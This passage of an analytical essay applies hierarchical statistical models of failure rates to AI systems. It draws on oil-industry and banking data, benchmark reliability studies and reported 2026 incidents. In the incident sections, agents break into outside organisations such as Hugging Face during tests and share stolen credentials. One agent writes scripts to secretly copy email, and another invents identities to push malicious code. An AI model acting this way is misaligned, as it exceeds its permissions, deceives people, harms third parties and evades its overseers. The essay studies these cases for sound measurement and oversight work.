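Exposure is easy to leave out and hard to replace. The Poisson probability of a count depends only on the product λ*t*, so a count with no exposure fits a high rate over a short time as well as a low rate over a long one. If an analyst can guess the exposure only to within a factor of ten either way, with 95 per cent confidence, the guess adds a variance of (ln 10/1.96)², or 1.38, to the estimated log rate. A record of *x* failures is then worth only this many failures with a known exposure:

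1 / (1/*x* + 1.38)

The result never exceeds 0.72, so even a thousand incidents would carry less information than one failure with a measured exposure.

### How oil companies share their failures

The offshore oil industry has shared failure records for more than 40 years through the OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data) project. Norway's petroleum regulator started the project in 1981 to collect data on safety equipment. A group of oil companies agreed to run it in 1983, and its scope then widened to include production equipment. *OREDA* (1985), a conference paper on the first handbook, describes how eight major companies extracted data on about 150 items from their existing repair records and related the failures to time in service.

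The OREDA project defines a failure as the end or degradation of an item's ability to perform its required function (Eisinger and Clavé, *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA®) collection*, 2018). Faults that inspectors find before anything stops also count if they need repair. Planned maintenance doesn't count. A shutdown due to external conditions doesn't count either, unless someone recorded maintenance work on the item. For example, a compressor that stops because the platform has lost power, and restarts without repair, isn't a failure under this definition.

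The definition also has three grades of severity. A critical failure is an immediate and complete loss of function, a degraded failure compromises the function without ending it, and an incipient failure is an imperfection with no immediate effect. Users can pool critical failures alone or treat the milder ones as precursors.

OREDA defines a boundary for each equipment class, which settles whether a part such as the control unit belongs to it. Each item, such as a single gas turbine, has one inventory record with its manufacturer and operating conditions, and every failure is attached to that record. Items that have never failed therefore stay in the database, and their running time counts toward exposure. By 2020 the project held data on more than 18,000 units with 43,000 failures, according to Offshore (2020), or about 2.4 failures per unit.

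Each OREDA member collects its own records or hires a contractor to do so, and a project manager checks them against common guidelines. Members also pay an annual fee for administration and upkeep. A company that joins late normally has to contribute both money and records from its own operations to see the earlier data. Without this requirement, a company could wait until others had built the database and then join cheaply.

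Members have full access. Contractors sign a confidentiality agreement and may use the data only for the member that hired them, while outsiders can subscribe to a subset. The records stay grouped by owner and installation, as a two-level model requires.

Eisinger and Clavé concede that a company's specific data would often be better than the pool's, but such data rarely exist.

### How banks share their losses

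Banks pool data on their losses from fraud, system failures and legal errors. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Losses from a flood at a branch therefore count, whereas OREDA would leave out a shutdown with an external cause.

ORX, an association that banks founded in 2002, collects records of losses of at least €20,000, while DIPO, the Italian banks' consortium, starts at €5,000. The threshold affects the count as much as the definition of a loss does. If loss sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of one, a bank would report four times as many losses to DIPO as to ORX.

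ORX's members also report their gross income, which serves as the measure of exposure. Income is a rough substitute for the number of transactions, since a rise in interest margins increases it without giving staff more chances to make a mistake.

Banks had a financial reason to share loss data. Under the Basel rules of 2004, large banks could use their own models to set the capital they held against operational losses, provided the models used external as well as internal loss data. The Basel Committee removed that option in its 2017 reforms.

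ORX removes the banks' names from the data before returning it to members. This works when dozens of banks take part, but it would work badly for four or five AI developers, because anyone could tell which developer had reported several hundred agents attacking one company.

### What AI developers published in 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached, or tried to reach, outside systems without authorisation, mostly during tests. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) counts five cases from July and August in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The disclosures often describe the failures in detail but rarely give the exposure.

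#### OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while working on a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board.

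METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An analyst could use the ratio, 58 per cent, as one link in a precursor chain, but a rate of attacks per run would also need the number of agents that never found the board. Because the agents gave one another instructions and shared stolen credentials, the attacks could be counted as 700 failures or as one.

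According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That is seven of the 69 days in OpenAI's timeline, which runs from the first note on the message board, on 12 May, to 19 July, when agents gained control of one of the company's own computing clusters.

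#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a denominator of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic searched these runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed, so reports from victims would not have supplied the count.

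The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, in which Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the wider search found no other case as severe.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 per 100,000, while seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, nearly 3,000 times lower. Neither is a good estimate of how often Claude attacks a real target when it is able to. The larger search included training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A useful exposure would be the number of runs in which Claude was instructed to attack and had a live connection by mistake. That number is probably far smaller than 141,006, which would make the rate higher.

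#### Meta, Google and xAI

Reports about the other developers include even less data on exposure. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit with Google's Gemini agents, and more than 24 internal posts in which Meta staff reported unprompted actions by Meta's Muse agent. Meta called Muse's reading of private messages and its unprompted behaviour "isolated incidents". We would need to know how many staff used Muse, and for how long, to tell whether two dozen reports is a lot.

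The same article reports both a count and an exposure for one case. Two of xAI's Grok Bot agents tried 31 times in five days to get into accounts at NewCore, about three attempts per agent per day. NewCore sells security for AI agents and chose to publish this case, so the rate may be far above that of a typical customer.

#### What counts as a failure

These companies have no shared definition of failure. Anthropic counts successful break-ins to real systems. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an event OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Anthropic's rule would exclude this event, though it might be an incipient failure under OREDA's grades.

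OREDA's exclusion of external conditions would be even harder to apply. In July, Anthropic judged its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, because a misconfiguration had left internet access open and Claude had been told in its prompts that it had none. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had read the evidence with bias and pursued the task recklessly. A rule that excluded failures due to the test environment might have removed all three incidents from the count in July and restored them afterwards.

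The unit of counting also varies. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry in a public incident monitor but covers all three July cases, so an analyst could count the same events as one entry, three incidents or six runs.

### A record with both numbers

In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a failure count with its exposure. Its *Incident Report* covers one hacking exercise that seven models attempted 122 times in all, with internet access and with the developers' protective filters turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

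AISI gives separate exposures for the two models involved, so an analyst can work out a rate for each:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Raw estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The beta-binomial model takes data in this form, and Mythos 5 looks seven times worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the binomial model assumes independent runs, and AISI warns that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and instructions on a public website that later agents found and used. If all nine Mythos 5 runs trace back to one agent's decision, the count is one in 43, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's one in 35.

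The runs counted as exposure also took place under unusual conditions. Some prompts contained an error that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Few of the agents' actions had any real effect, so most of these runs would not count under Anthropic's rule, which includes only successful break-ins.

### Counts that depend on who is counting

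Outside bodies have tried to count incidents across companies. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. According to Inc. Russia, California's attorney general cites at least 80 incidents in a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in mid-November and alleges that most had not been public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, many of which may turn out to be trivial or false alarms. These totals differ by a factor of several hundred, and none is reported with an exposure.

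The ledger is also difficult to sort by system. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 12 per cent of the disclosures, or about seven of the 59, name the exact model and version. For the rest, the analyst would know the developer at best and could not estimate a rate for each model.

Disclosure delays also distort the count. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. If delays follow an exponential distribution with that median, only about 28 per cent of the incidents from the last 70 days are public, so a newly released model looks safer than it is. The true median is probably longer, because the ledger omits incidents that are still secret.

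### What the reporting rules ask for

Fischer and Presta (*AI Goes Off Script*, 2026) note that companies now decide what to report, when and how after an AI system breaks out of its limits, and that governments want this to change. The EU and California already require some reports, and New York will from 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign, adds deadlines. A developer has two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for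 a death. Reports under the code should include the chain of events, the model involved and any related patterns, such as aggregate data on near misses. The near-miss data come closest to measuring exposure, but a developer could comply by giving only a count.

The duty applies to providers of models on the EU market. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so it is debatable whether the duty covers such a case. The AI Act also has a reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the EU has postponed the main obligations for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

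California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July break-ins injured nobody, so they would have to qualify under the deception clause, which leaves room for dispute.

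A California incident report gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and, after amendments, largely follows California's approach. Neither state asks how many runs or hours the model had completed.

Even if a regulator received every report due under these rules, it would therefore have counts without exposure. A developer with no incidents would file nothing, and the regulator could not tell whether it had looked for any. OREDA avoids both problems because its inventory lists every item, whether or not it has failed. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a regular report from each developer giving the number of agent runs, by model and type of task, even when it has no incidents to report.

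### How selective disclosure biases a pool

An invented example shows what goes wrong when developers choose whether to publish. Sixteen developers each complete 1,000 agent runs. Eight have no failures, four have one each, two have two each, one has three and one has five. In total, there are 16 failures in 16,000 runs, or one per 1,000.

The analyst fits a gamma population to the mean and variance of the counts. With all the records, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2, which gives gamma(1, 1,000 runs). The table also shows the result when only developers with a failure publish, as when a disclosure follows an incident, and the result when the two worst developers don't publish. Rates are failures per 1,000 runs.

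| Who publishes | Pooled rate | Variance of the counts | Estimate for a developer with 0 failures | Estimate for the developer with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| The 8 with at least one failure | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| All but the 2 with three or more | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The pooled rate doubles when only developers with failures publish, and nearly halves when the worst two do not publish. In both cases the variance equals the mean, as it would by chance alone, so the model estimates zero spread between developers and gives them all the same rate. The exact match is specific to these numbers, but dropping one end of the distribution generally makes the remaining developers look more alike. In the second row, the estimate for the developer with five failures falls from 3.0 to 2.0, even though the pooled rate rises, because the developers without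 failures did not publish.

Unequal openness, by contrast, creates spread in the recorded rates. If two developers have the same true rate, but one discloses 90 per cent of its failures and the other 10 per cent, their recorded rates differ by a factor of nine. The more open developer looks worse, and the other's low count also pulls down the population mean. The threat of lawsuits adds to the incentive to withhold failures, since each disclosure can become evidence. Oil companies, which share their records in confidence, face less of this pressure.

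#### Correcting for missing records

An analyst who knows the rule for disclosure can build it into the model. If only developers with failures publish, the analyst divides the probability of each count by the probability of at least one failure. With this correction, the eight published records in the example give the correct rate of 1.0 per 1,000 runs if the analyst assumes the true spread among developers (α = 1), and 1.6 if the analyst assumes that all developers have the same failure rate. The records are only 1.4 times as probable under the first assumption as under the second, so they aren't enough to determine which is right.

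The first version also implies eight silent developers, who ran such agents and found nothing, while the second implies about two. Knowing the actual number would be enough to choose between the versions.

Bank analysts faced a harder version of the problem with databases of losses compiled from press reports, where large losses are more likely to appear. Patrick de Fontnouvelle and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston assumed that a loss becomes public only if it exceeds an unobserved threshold that varies at random. They estimated the distributions of the threshold and the loss sizes together. This method requires hundreds of losses of known size, but AI incidents are too few and have no agreed severity scale.

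Outside access to developers' records would reduce the need for such corrections. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has begun a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations can examine its experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. These reviewers could count runs as well as incidents. But Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons, so the company would still influence which runs are counted in the exposure.

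## Hierarchical models already applied to AI systems

Researchers who apply hierarchical models to AI systems have mostly started from benchmark scores, because benchmarks provide counts of both failures and attempts, which incident disclosures usually lack. The failures in these data are wrong answers, which are common.

### Pooling the tasks of one model

HiBayES, a statistical framework published in 2025, fits multilevel regressions to test results that fall into nested groups, such as Python problems within coding. For answers that are either right or wrong, a regression of this kind has the form

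ln(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = m + dᵢ + sᵢⱼ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of success in subdomain *j* of domain *i*, dᵢ is the difference between the domain and the overall level m, and sᵢⱼ is the difference between the subdomain and its domain. As in the model of sources within industrial sectors, each set of differences comes from a population distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that HiBayES uses non-informative priors and assumes that the test questions represent real use.

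Their own model, HIP-LLM, drops both of those features. It replaces the single prior with a set of priors, and it weights each kind of task by the operational profile, the distribution of tasks that a system meets in actual use. For each subdomain, *C*ᵢⱼ is the number of correct answers out of *N*ᵢⱼ and θᵢⱼ is the probability of success:

*C*ᵢⱼ ~ binomial(*N*ᵢⱼ, θᵢⱼ)

θᵢⱼ ~ beta(μᵢνᵢ, (1 − μᵢ)νᵢ)

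μᵢ ~ beta(aᵢ, bᵢ), νᵢ ~ gamma(cᵢ, dᵢ)

The population mean for the domain is μᵢ, and νᵢ is the α + β of the diesel generator example, measured in tasks. The population mean therefore has weight νᵢ/(νᵢ + *N*ᵢⱼ) in each subdomain's estimate. Only subdomains of the same domain share a population. The researchers treat domains such as coding and law as independent, reasoning that they draw on different skills.

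The operational profile then combines the estimates. With weights Ωᵢⱼ for subdomains and *W*ᵢ for domains, the overall success probability is

*p* = Σ *W*ᵢ Σ Ωᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ

and the probability of completing the next *n* tasks without a failure is *p*ⁿ, averaged over the posterior.

In their main tests, a and b range from 1 to 12 and c and d from 1 to 25, and the model outputs the lowest and highest results. Setting a separate range for each parameter can include beliefs that nobody holds. In one illustration, an assessor expects a success rate of 80 to 90 per cent on reasoning tasks, which the researchers represent by letting a range from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. The pairs (8, 2) and (18, 2) have means of 80 and 90 per cent, but the ranges also include (8, 4), which has a mean of 67 per cent.

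#### Ten tasks in a row for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic on four public benchmarks. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Domain (weight) | Benchmark | Success rate | Weight within domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (0.149) | MBPP, short Python tasks | 45.0% | 0.204 |
| Coding (0.149) | DS-1000, data science code | 49.3% | 0.796 |
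| Reasoning (0.851) | BoolQ, yes-or-no questions on a passage | 90.0% | 0.483 |
| Reasoning (0.851) | RACE-H, school reading comprehension | 84.0% | 0.517 |

The raw success rates are close to the model's estimates because the benchmarks are large. MBPP is the smallest, with 257 tasks in one of the tests. The largest prior mean for ν is 25 tasks, which gives the population a weight of only 25/282, or 9 per cent. The profile then gives

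- coding: 0.204 × 0.450 + 0.796 × 0.493 = 0.484;
- reasoning: 0.483 × 0.900 + 0.517 × 0.840 = 0.869;
- overall: 0.149 × 0.484 + 0.851 × 0.869 = 0.812.

The chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.812¹⁰, or about 12 per cent.

The overall figure depends much more on the operational profile than on the pooling. Because they had no usage data, the researchers weighted each benchmark by its size, which they say would not suit a real deployment. Reading comprehension counts for 85 per cent of use only because its benchmarks have more questions. For a team that uses the model for coding 90 per cent of the time, the same success rates give an overall figure of 52 per cent.

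The calculation also assumes that each of the ten tasks is drawn independently from the whole mixture. If instead 15 per cent of users only write code and the rest only ask about texts, the average success rate per task is still 81 per cent, but the chance of ten successes in a row, averaged over users, is 0.851 × 0.869¹⁰ + 0.149 × 0.484¹⁰, or 21 per cent.

The published comparison of the four models is less reliable than the method because its results for GPT-4o conflict. One table lists GPT-4o at 55 per cent on RACE-H, which would put its overall success rate at about 68 per cent, the lowest of the four. In the text and charts, it is just behind Sonnet 4.5, and all four models are between 80 and 87 per cent.

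#### A comparison with a known answer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also compared several methods on simulated data for which they knew the true overall success rate, 58.6 per cent. The four subdomains had 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 tasks. The table gives errors in percentage points, with 90 per cent intervals in per cent:

| Method | Error, true profile | Interval, true profile | Error, weights by dataset size | Interval, weights by dataset size |
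|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each subdomain alone | 0.8 | 54.9 to 60.6 | 1.3 | 55.5 to 59.2 |
| HiBayES | 1.1 | 54.6 to 60.1 | 1.3 | 55.5 to 59.2 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.4 to 1.2 | 54.5 to 61.0 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 55.3 to 59.4 |

Partial pooling did not improve on separate estimates, and the differences between methods are small compared with the intervals. This is expected from the weights, since estimates based on 100 or more tasks per subdomain gain little from sharing data. A simulation with five or ten tasks per subdomain would have been a better test of pooling, but with only two subdomains per domain, the hyperprior would largely determine how much the estimates are pooled.

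Weighting by dataset size increased the error of all three methods and narrowed their intervals by more than a third. These weights favour the subdomains with the most data, where estimates are most precise, so a wrong profile can make a result look more certain. A second simulation used ten times as much data, but its HIP-LLM results contain an error, since in two of three cases the median lies outside the method's own 90 per cent interval.

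### Combining agents from three developers

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) extends HIP-LLM to systems in which several AI agents work on the same task. Its test case is a system that extracts the official hazard statements for a substance from saved European Chemicals Agency web pages. Three agents read each page separately, and a voting program keeps every statement that a majority report. The agents use GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model from Alibaba.

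The hierarchical model pools two kinds of substance within each agent, those with one hazard statement and those with several. It does not pool the agents. The next step combines their separate estimates. If Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail on the same page and θ_V is the probability that the voting program itself fails, the system's failure probability is

θ_V + (1 − θ_V)Φ

More agents can reduce Φ, but the system can never fail less often than its voting program.

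Tunctürk and colleagues gave each agent nine substances ten times and assumed that 80 per cent of real requests would involve several statements. The table shows the range of estimated failure probabilities across the set of priors, first with every call counted as a separate trial and then with every substance counted once:

| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Estimate, counting calls | Estimate, counting substances |
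|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 34% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% | 12% to 42% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 34% to 38% | 33% to 56% |
| Majority vote, calculated | – | – | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 41% |

No agent failed on the substances with one statement, but the upper ends of the estimated failure rates for that group are 7.6 per cent for GPT-5-mini, 11.5 per cent for Gemini and 13.7 per cent for Qwen. The upper end is higher for agents that failed more on the other group. Because of the pooling, a clean record on easy pages counts for less when an agent does badly on hard ones.

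These ranges reflect only the choice of prior, not chance variation. For substances with several statements, Gemini's range is 10 to 13 per cent, but a Jeffreys prior with 7 failures in 69 calls gives a 90 per cent credible interval of roughly 5 to 17 per cent.

When calls are counted, the vote is better than the middle agent but not clearly better than the best one. At the upper end of the estimates for several statements, Gemini fails with probability 0.129 and Qwen with probability 0.437. If their failures are independent, both fail on 5.6 per cent of pages, which is most of the system's 6.9 per cent failure rate. GPT-5-mini alone fails on 2.6 per cent. If the voting program failed on 5 per cent of requests, the system would do little better than Gemini alone.

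The researchers allow for a common cause, but only one that makes all three agents fail at once, and they cap its probability at the failure probability of the best agent. Even the largest common cause in their analysis therefore raises the upper estimate only from 6.2 to 7.2 per cent. Their definition does not cover a page on which Gemini and Qwen fail but GPT-5-mini does not. If Qwen failed on every page where Gemini failed, the vote would fail on about 13 per cent of pages with several statements instead of 7.

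In the actual runs, the vote failed once in 90. A server error had removed Gemini's answer and Qwen had left out a statement, so the two remaining agents disagreed. The mathematical model had no term for a missing agent.

### When trials are not independent

HIP-LLM and its extension assume that, given the success probability, tasks succeed or fail independently, each with that probability. To make this assumption plausible, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues cleared the conversation before every question. They restrict HIP-LLM to tasks that start afresh, and say that agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools need a different kind of model.

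Repeated attempts at one task are far from independent, even when the model has no memory of earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 47.1 per cent of the 257 MBPP tasks with one attempt and 49.4 per cent within three attempts. If each attempt had an independent 47.1 per cent chance of success, three attempts would have solved 85 per cent. The model mostly fails the same tasks each time, so repeating a task adds little evidence about how it will do on a new one.

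With *m* runs of each task and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same task, *n* runs contain about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Each agent in the chemical study made about 90 calls, ten for each substance. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth 16 independent calls, and if it is 1, they are worth nine. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and the last column of their results shows its size. Counting substances instead of calls raises the upper estimate for GPT-5-mini from 3.6 to 34 per cent, and the estimates for the vote and the best agent then overlap almost completely.

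The clustering also weakens a check on the voting system. Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together about three times if their calls were independent, but they never did. However, all of Gemini's failures involved one substance and all of Qwen's involved three others. If each model's substances were picked at random from the seven, there would be a 4 in 7 chance of no overlap.

In long agent runs, successive steps are dependent. An agent that misreads its instructions early on may act on the mistake for hours, and one that finds a way round a restriction may use it again. Suppose an agent fails on 1 per cent of steps that follow a success but on 51 per cent of steps that follow a failure. Its long-run failure rate is 0.01/(1 + 0.01 − 0.51), or 2 per cent, and failures come in clusters of about two. A thousand such steps provide about as much information about the failure rate as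 333 independent ones. An analyst who ignores this dependence will attribute some of the extra scatter to real differences between systems, so the hierarchical model will pool too little.

An analyst can avoid dependence between steps by counting a whole run as one trial, but a run of several days then adds only one trial to the exposure. The runs must also be independent. Clearing each agent's memory does not ensure this if later agents can use what earlier ones left online, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise.

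Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the effect of memory by putting 300 BoolQ questions to a model in one continuous session, during which the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then assumed that memory raises the success rate from 91.5 to 94.0 or 94.5 per cent and found that the overall estimates shifted smoothly. This shows how a change in the average affects the estimates, but not how much wider the interval should be when one failure makes the next more likely, which is the main concern for a long run. They suggest building on older software reliability models in which each outcome depends on the one before, as in the 1 and 51 per cent example.

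### Pooling tasks in a biology trial

Hierarchical models can also estimate how much an AI system changes what people can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Using harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

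The planned comparison was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial had little power to detect a difference because its designers had assumed much higher success rates, of 40 and 19 per cent. However, the group with language models did better in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent.

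Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks after the trial had ended. They compared four Bayesian models and chose the one that best predicted left-out data. In outline, the chance that person *i* succeeds at task *j* is

ln(*p*ᵢⱼ/(1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + bⱼ*x*ᵢ + uᵢ, bⱼ ~ normal(b, τ²)

where aⱼ sets the difficulty of the task, *x*ᵢ is 1 for people with language models and 0 for the others, and uᵢ is the person's skill. The effects bⱼ come from one population, so the tasks share evidence about the effect of language models.

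Pooling reversed the direction of the main result. The estimated ratio for the three central tasks rose from 0.79 to 1.32 (95 per cent credible interval 0.69 to 2.35), because nine completions carry little weight against the evidence from individual tasks. For a new task of the same general kind, the hierarchical model predicts that people with language models succeed about 1.4 times as often (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that the ratio exceeds one.

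This is weak evidence of a modest benefit. With only five tasks, the prior influences how far the result for one task carries over to the next. The four models gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks. The prediction also assumes that a new task is exchangeable with these five, which range from measuring liquids to producing a virus. The same effect on the odds also produces different ratios of success rates depending on the task's difficulty. If language models multiply the odds of success by 1.5, the success rate rises by a factor of 1.46 on a task that 5 per cent of people complete without them, but by a factor of only 1.18 on a task that 55 per cent complete.

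Hong and colleagues say the upper end of the interval probably rules out more than a 2.62-fold benefit. That limit applies to mid-2025 models and to novices with four hours of training in using them. They warn against treating the result as a worst case.

### From one version or developer to another

An older version of a model is an obvious source of evidence about its replacement. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, tested this idea with simulated models. Their method isn't hierarchical. It adds the old version's answers to each question directly to the prior. After *D* trials of the old version and *N* of the new one, the estimated chance of a correct answer to a question is

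(1 + correct answers from both versions)/(2 + *D* + *N*)

One study simulated eight models answering 30 questions and then changed each model slightly at random. In about 86 per cent of simulations, these changes altered the ranking of the eight. The old results helped to rank the new versions correctly when there were few new trials. With 16 old trials per question, however, the prior eventually made the ranking worse than using no old data.

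The harm arises because an old trial counts as much as a new one, however much the model has changed. A hierarchical model would estimate the difference between versions and discount the old results accordingly, but it would need records from several pairs of versions. The simulation also assumed small random changes, whereas a real update may eliminate one kind of failure and introduce another.

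None of these analyses pools failure rates across developers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues fit each model separately and then compare results, even when two models come from the same company. Tunctürk and colleagues combine agents from three developers in one system, but Gemini's failures have no effect on the estimate for GPT-5-mini. In the biology trial, participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so its estimate averages over all three and can't be used to tell whether one helped more than another. These are only a few examples, and a model that treats developers as a population may have been published elsewhere. Adding a developer level would be a small mathematical step, since a regression like that of HiBayES can take another level.

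### Estimating rates too rare to count

The benchmark failures in these studies are common enough to count, but the most serious failures may occur once in 100,000 runs or less. Measuring such low rates directly takes many tests. Even 2,800 tests without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 930.

Researchers have developed several methods for estimating how often a rare failure occurs in a single model. Most make the failure more frequent under controlled conditions, measure its rate, and use that to calculate the rate in the original model. Some of these fit a trend to several measurements, while others reweight each observed failure by how likely the original model was to produce it. A separate set of methods forecasts how often a rare failure will appear across many inputs or as use grows.

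Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the difference between a model before and after safety training to find the conditions in which a failure is common. Their estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 cases in which a model might write insecure code. For rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, the method needed about 1,000 labelled outputs and a scan without labels, while direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands of labelled outputs.

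Such estimates could replace counts in a hierarchical model if the analyst weights them correctly. If the errors are roughly normal on the logarithmic scale and nine in ten are within a factor of three, their variance is (ln 3/1.645)², or 0.45. A count of *x* failures gives the log rate a variance of about 1/*x*, so one of these estimates is worth about two observed failures. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 would then carry about as much weight as two failures in 200,000 runs. At that rate, testing 1,000 outputs directly would produce 0.01 failures on average.

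The weight should be lower if the errors are similar across systems. The worst estimates were also off by well over a factor of three, with one about an eighth of the direct count and another five times the direct count. Reichherzer and colleagues tested versions of only one model, Qwen3-8B, on fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Their method also needs the token probabilities of both versions, which developers have for their own models but outsiders usually lack for closed ones. It estimates only failures that the analyst has specified in advance and can recognise automatically, so it would not have supplied a rate for an unforeseen event such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

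## Which comparisons could justify pooling across AI models and developers

A failure count from one AI system is evidence about another only if the two failure rates are likely to be close. The discount formula for lost offsite power turns this closeness into a number. Let *d*² be the variance of the difference between the natural logarithms of the two rates. A record of *x*₀ failures in one system is then worth this many failures in the other:

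1 / (1/*x*₀ + *d*²)

The result never exceeds 1/*d*², however long the outside record. This ceiling puts the candidate pools on one scale, from the closest to the most distant:

| Source of the outside record | What the systems share | What breaks the similarity | Most failures the record can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, another customer | Weights and training | Different tasks, tools and filters | About 8 |
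| Developer's previous model | Much of the data, methods and staff | Deliberate fixes, new abilities | About 0.9 |
| Another developer's model | Public data, similar methods | Different safety training | About 0.4 |
| Another technology | Rare failures in complex systems | Nearly everything else | None for the rate itself |

The ceilings of 0.9 and 0.4 come from failure rates on a single benchmark, and the ceiling of 8 rests on an assumption.

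### One model in several deployments

The most closely related systems to pool are deployments of one model for several customers. They share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, so a fault in the weights is present in every deployment. The deployments differ in the tasks, instructions and tools that customers give the model, and in the filters around it.

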